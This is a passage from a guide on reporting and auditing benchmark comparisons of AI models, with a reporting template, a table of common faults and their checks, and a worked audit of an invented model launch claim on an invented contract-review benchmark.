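| Prompts | Four, drawn at random from 900 staff messages; full text attached |
| Prompt search | None for either model |
| Conditions | No tools, medium effort, limit of 8,000 tokens, five runs of each combination |
| Grading | Judge model with the answer key; staff checked 200 replies and agreed on 197 |
| Unreadable replies | A 0.8%, B 1.1%, counted as wrong |
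| Scores | A 63, B 62; A's lead by prompt +4, −4, +3, +1 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for A's lead −4.7 to +6.7, allowing for the choice of prompts but not of questions |
| Cost | Average tokens and price per reply for each model |
| Other tests | Two more benchmarks, results attached |
| Data | Every prompt, reply and mark |
| Conclusion | No clear difference on these questions; not tested on other subjects or with tools |

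For a comparison of tuned prompts, the entry on prompt search should give the number of prompts tried for each model, the questions used for tuning, and the winning prompt's score on new questions. For a comparison of agents, the entry on conditions should list the harness settings.

The row of leads by prompt takes up almost no space and is probably the most useful line in the template. With it, a reader can see at once that the order of the models reverses between prompts, and can recalculate the interval.

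### Auditing someone else's comparison

Most published comparisons give only a headline, a table of scores and a few footnotes. Readers can often spot a possible fault from these, but they can seldom prove it.

| Fault | Visible sign | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Models got different prompts | A footnote mentions a special instruction for one model, or a rival's score comes from its developer | Run both models with both prompts |
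| One model got more tuning | "Optimised prompt" beside one name only | Repeat the search with the same elicitation budget for each |
| The prompt happens to suit one model | One prompt and a small lead | Run several prompts and see whether the order changes |
| The score is the luckiest of several | "Best", "highest" or "up to" | Score the chosen prompt or setting on new questions, or average all runs |
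| The grader missed correct answers | A score below chance, or a huge gap between similar prompts | Regrade all the saved replies by a second method |
| The lead is luck | No interval, or no mention of how many questions | Count the questions that only one model got right and apply McNemar's test |
| The tester reported only the successes | One striking result with a p-value just under 0.05 | Get the full list of tests and correct for their number |
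| Models answered different questions | Exclusions, refusals or a "subset" | Rescore both models on the same questions |
| Models used different amounts of computing | "High compute", voting or several attempts | Match the attempts, or compare scores at equal cost |
| One model had practised | A big lead on an old public benchmark and none on newer ones | Test both on unpublished questions, or train both first |
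| The claim is wider than the test | "Best at coding" after one benchmark | Test the models on the reader's own tasks |

Rescoring on shared questions, regrading and McNemar's test are sensible first checks because they need no new runs. They use replies the tester already has, so a refusal to share those replies is worth noting.

### A launch announcement

The table can be tried on an invented announcement for a model called Heron 3, tested on an equally invented benchmark of 400 questions:

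> Heron 3 is the new leader in contract review. It scores 84.3% on ClauseBench, ahead of Plover Max at 81.5%. We ran Heron at maximum effort with an optimised prompt and report the best of five runs. We left out 18 questions that Heron's safety filter blocked. Plover's score comes from its developer's launch report.

The exclusions are the easiest part to check. Heron got 322 of the remaining 382 questions right. If the 18 blocked questions count as failures, its score is 322 out of 400, or 80.5 per cent, and it trails Plover by a point. A law firm would probably count them that way, since a contract the filter blocks goes unreviewed. It would also be fair to leave out the same 18 questions for Plover, but its score could then be from 80.6 to 85.3 per cent, depending on how many of the 18 it answered correctly. Plover's developer could settle this by releasing its results for each question.

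"Best of five runs" probably means that Heron took the whole test five times and the company reported the highest score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of five will on average be about 1.2 points above Heron's mean score, which is over 40 per cent of the lead. The phrase could also mean that a question counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. That would be a much easier test than one attempt per question, so the reader needs to know which was meant.

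The announcement doesn't mention how the company optimised the prompt. If the company used the same 400 questions, that also inflated the score. Plover's prompt and effort setting are unknown and may have been just as favourable.

Even if none of this mattered, the lead would be weak evidence. Without results for each question, a reader has to treat the two scores as separate samples, which makes the standard error of the difference about 2.7 points, almost as large as the 2.8-point lead.

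A law firm choosing between the two could run its own test for a modest price. Four prompts drawn from its lawyers' messages, 400 questions, two models and three runs would produce 9,600 replies. The firm should leave both safety filters on, count blocked questions as failures and use the effort setting it intends to pay for. Until someone runs such a test, the announcement supports only the claim that, if "best of five" has its more likely meaning, Heron's best run with a tuned prompt and maximum effort scored 84.3 per cent on the questions its filter let through.
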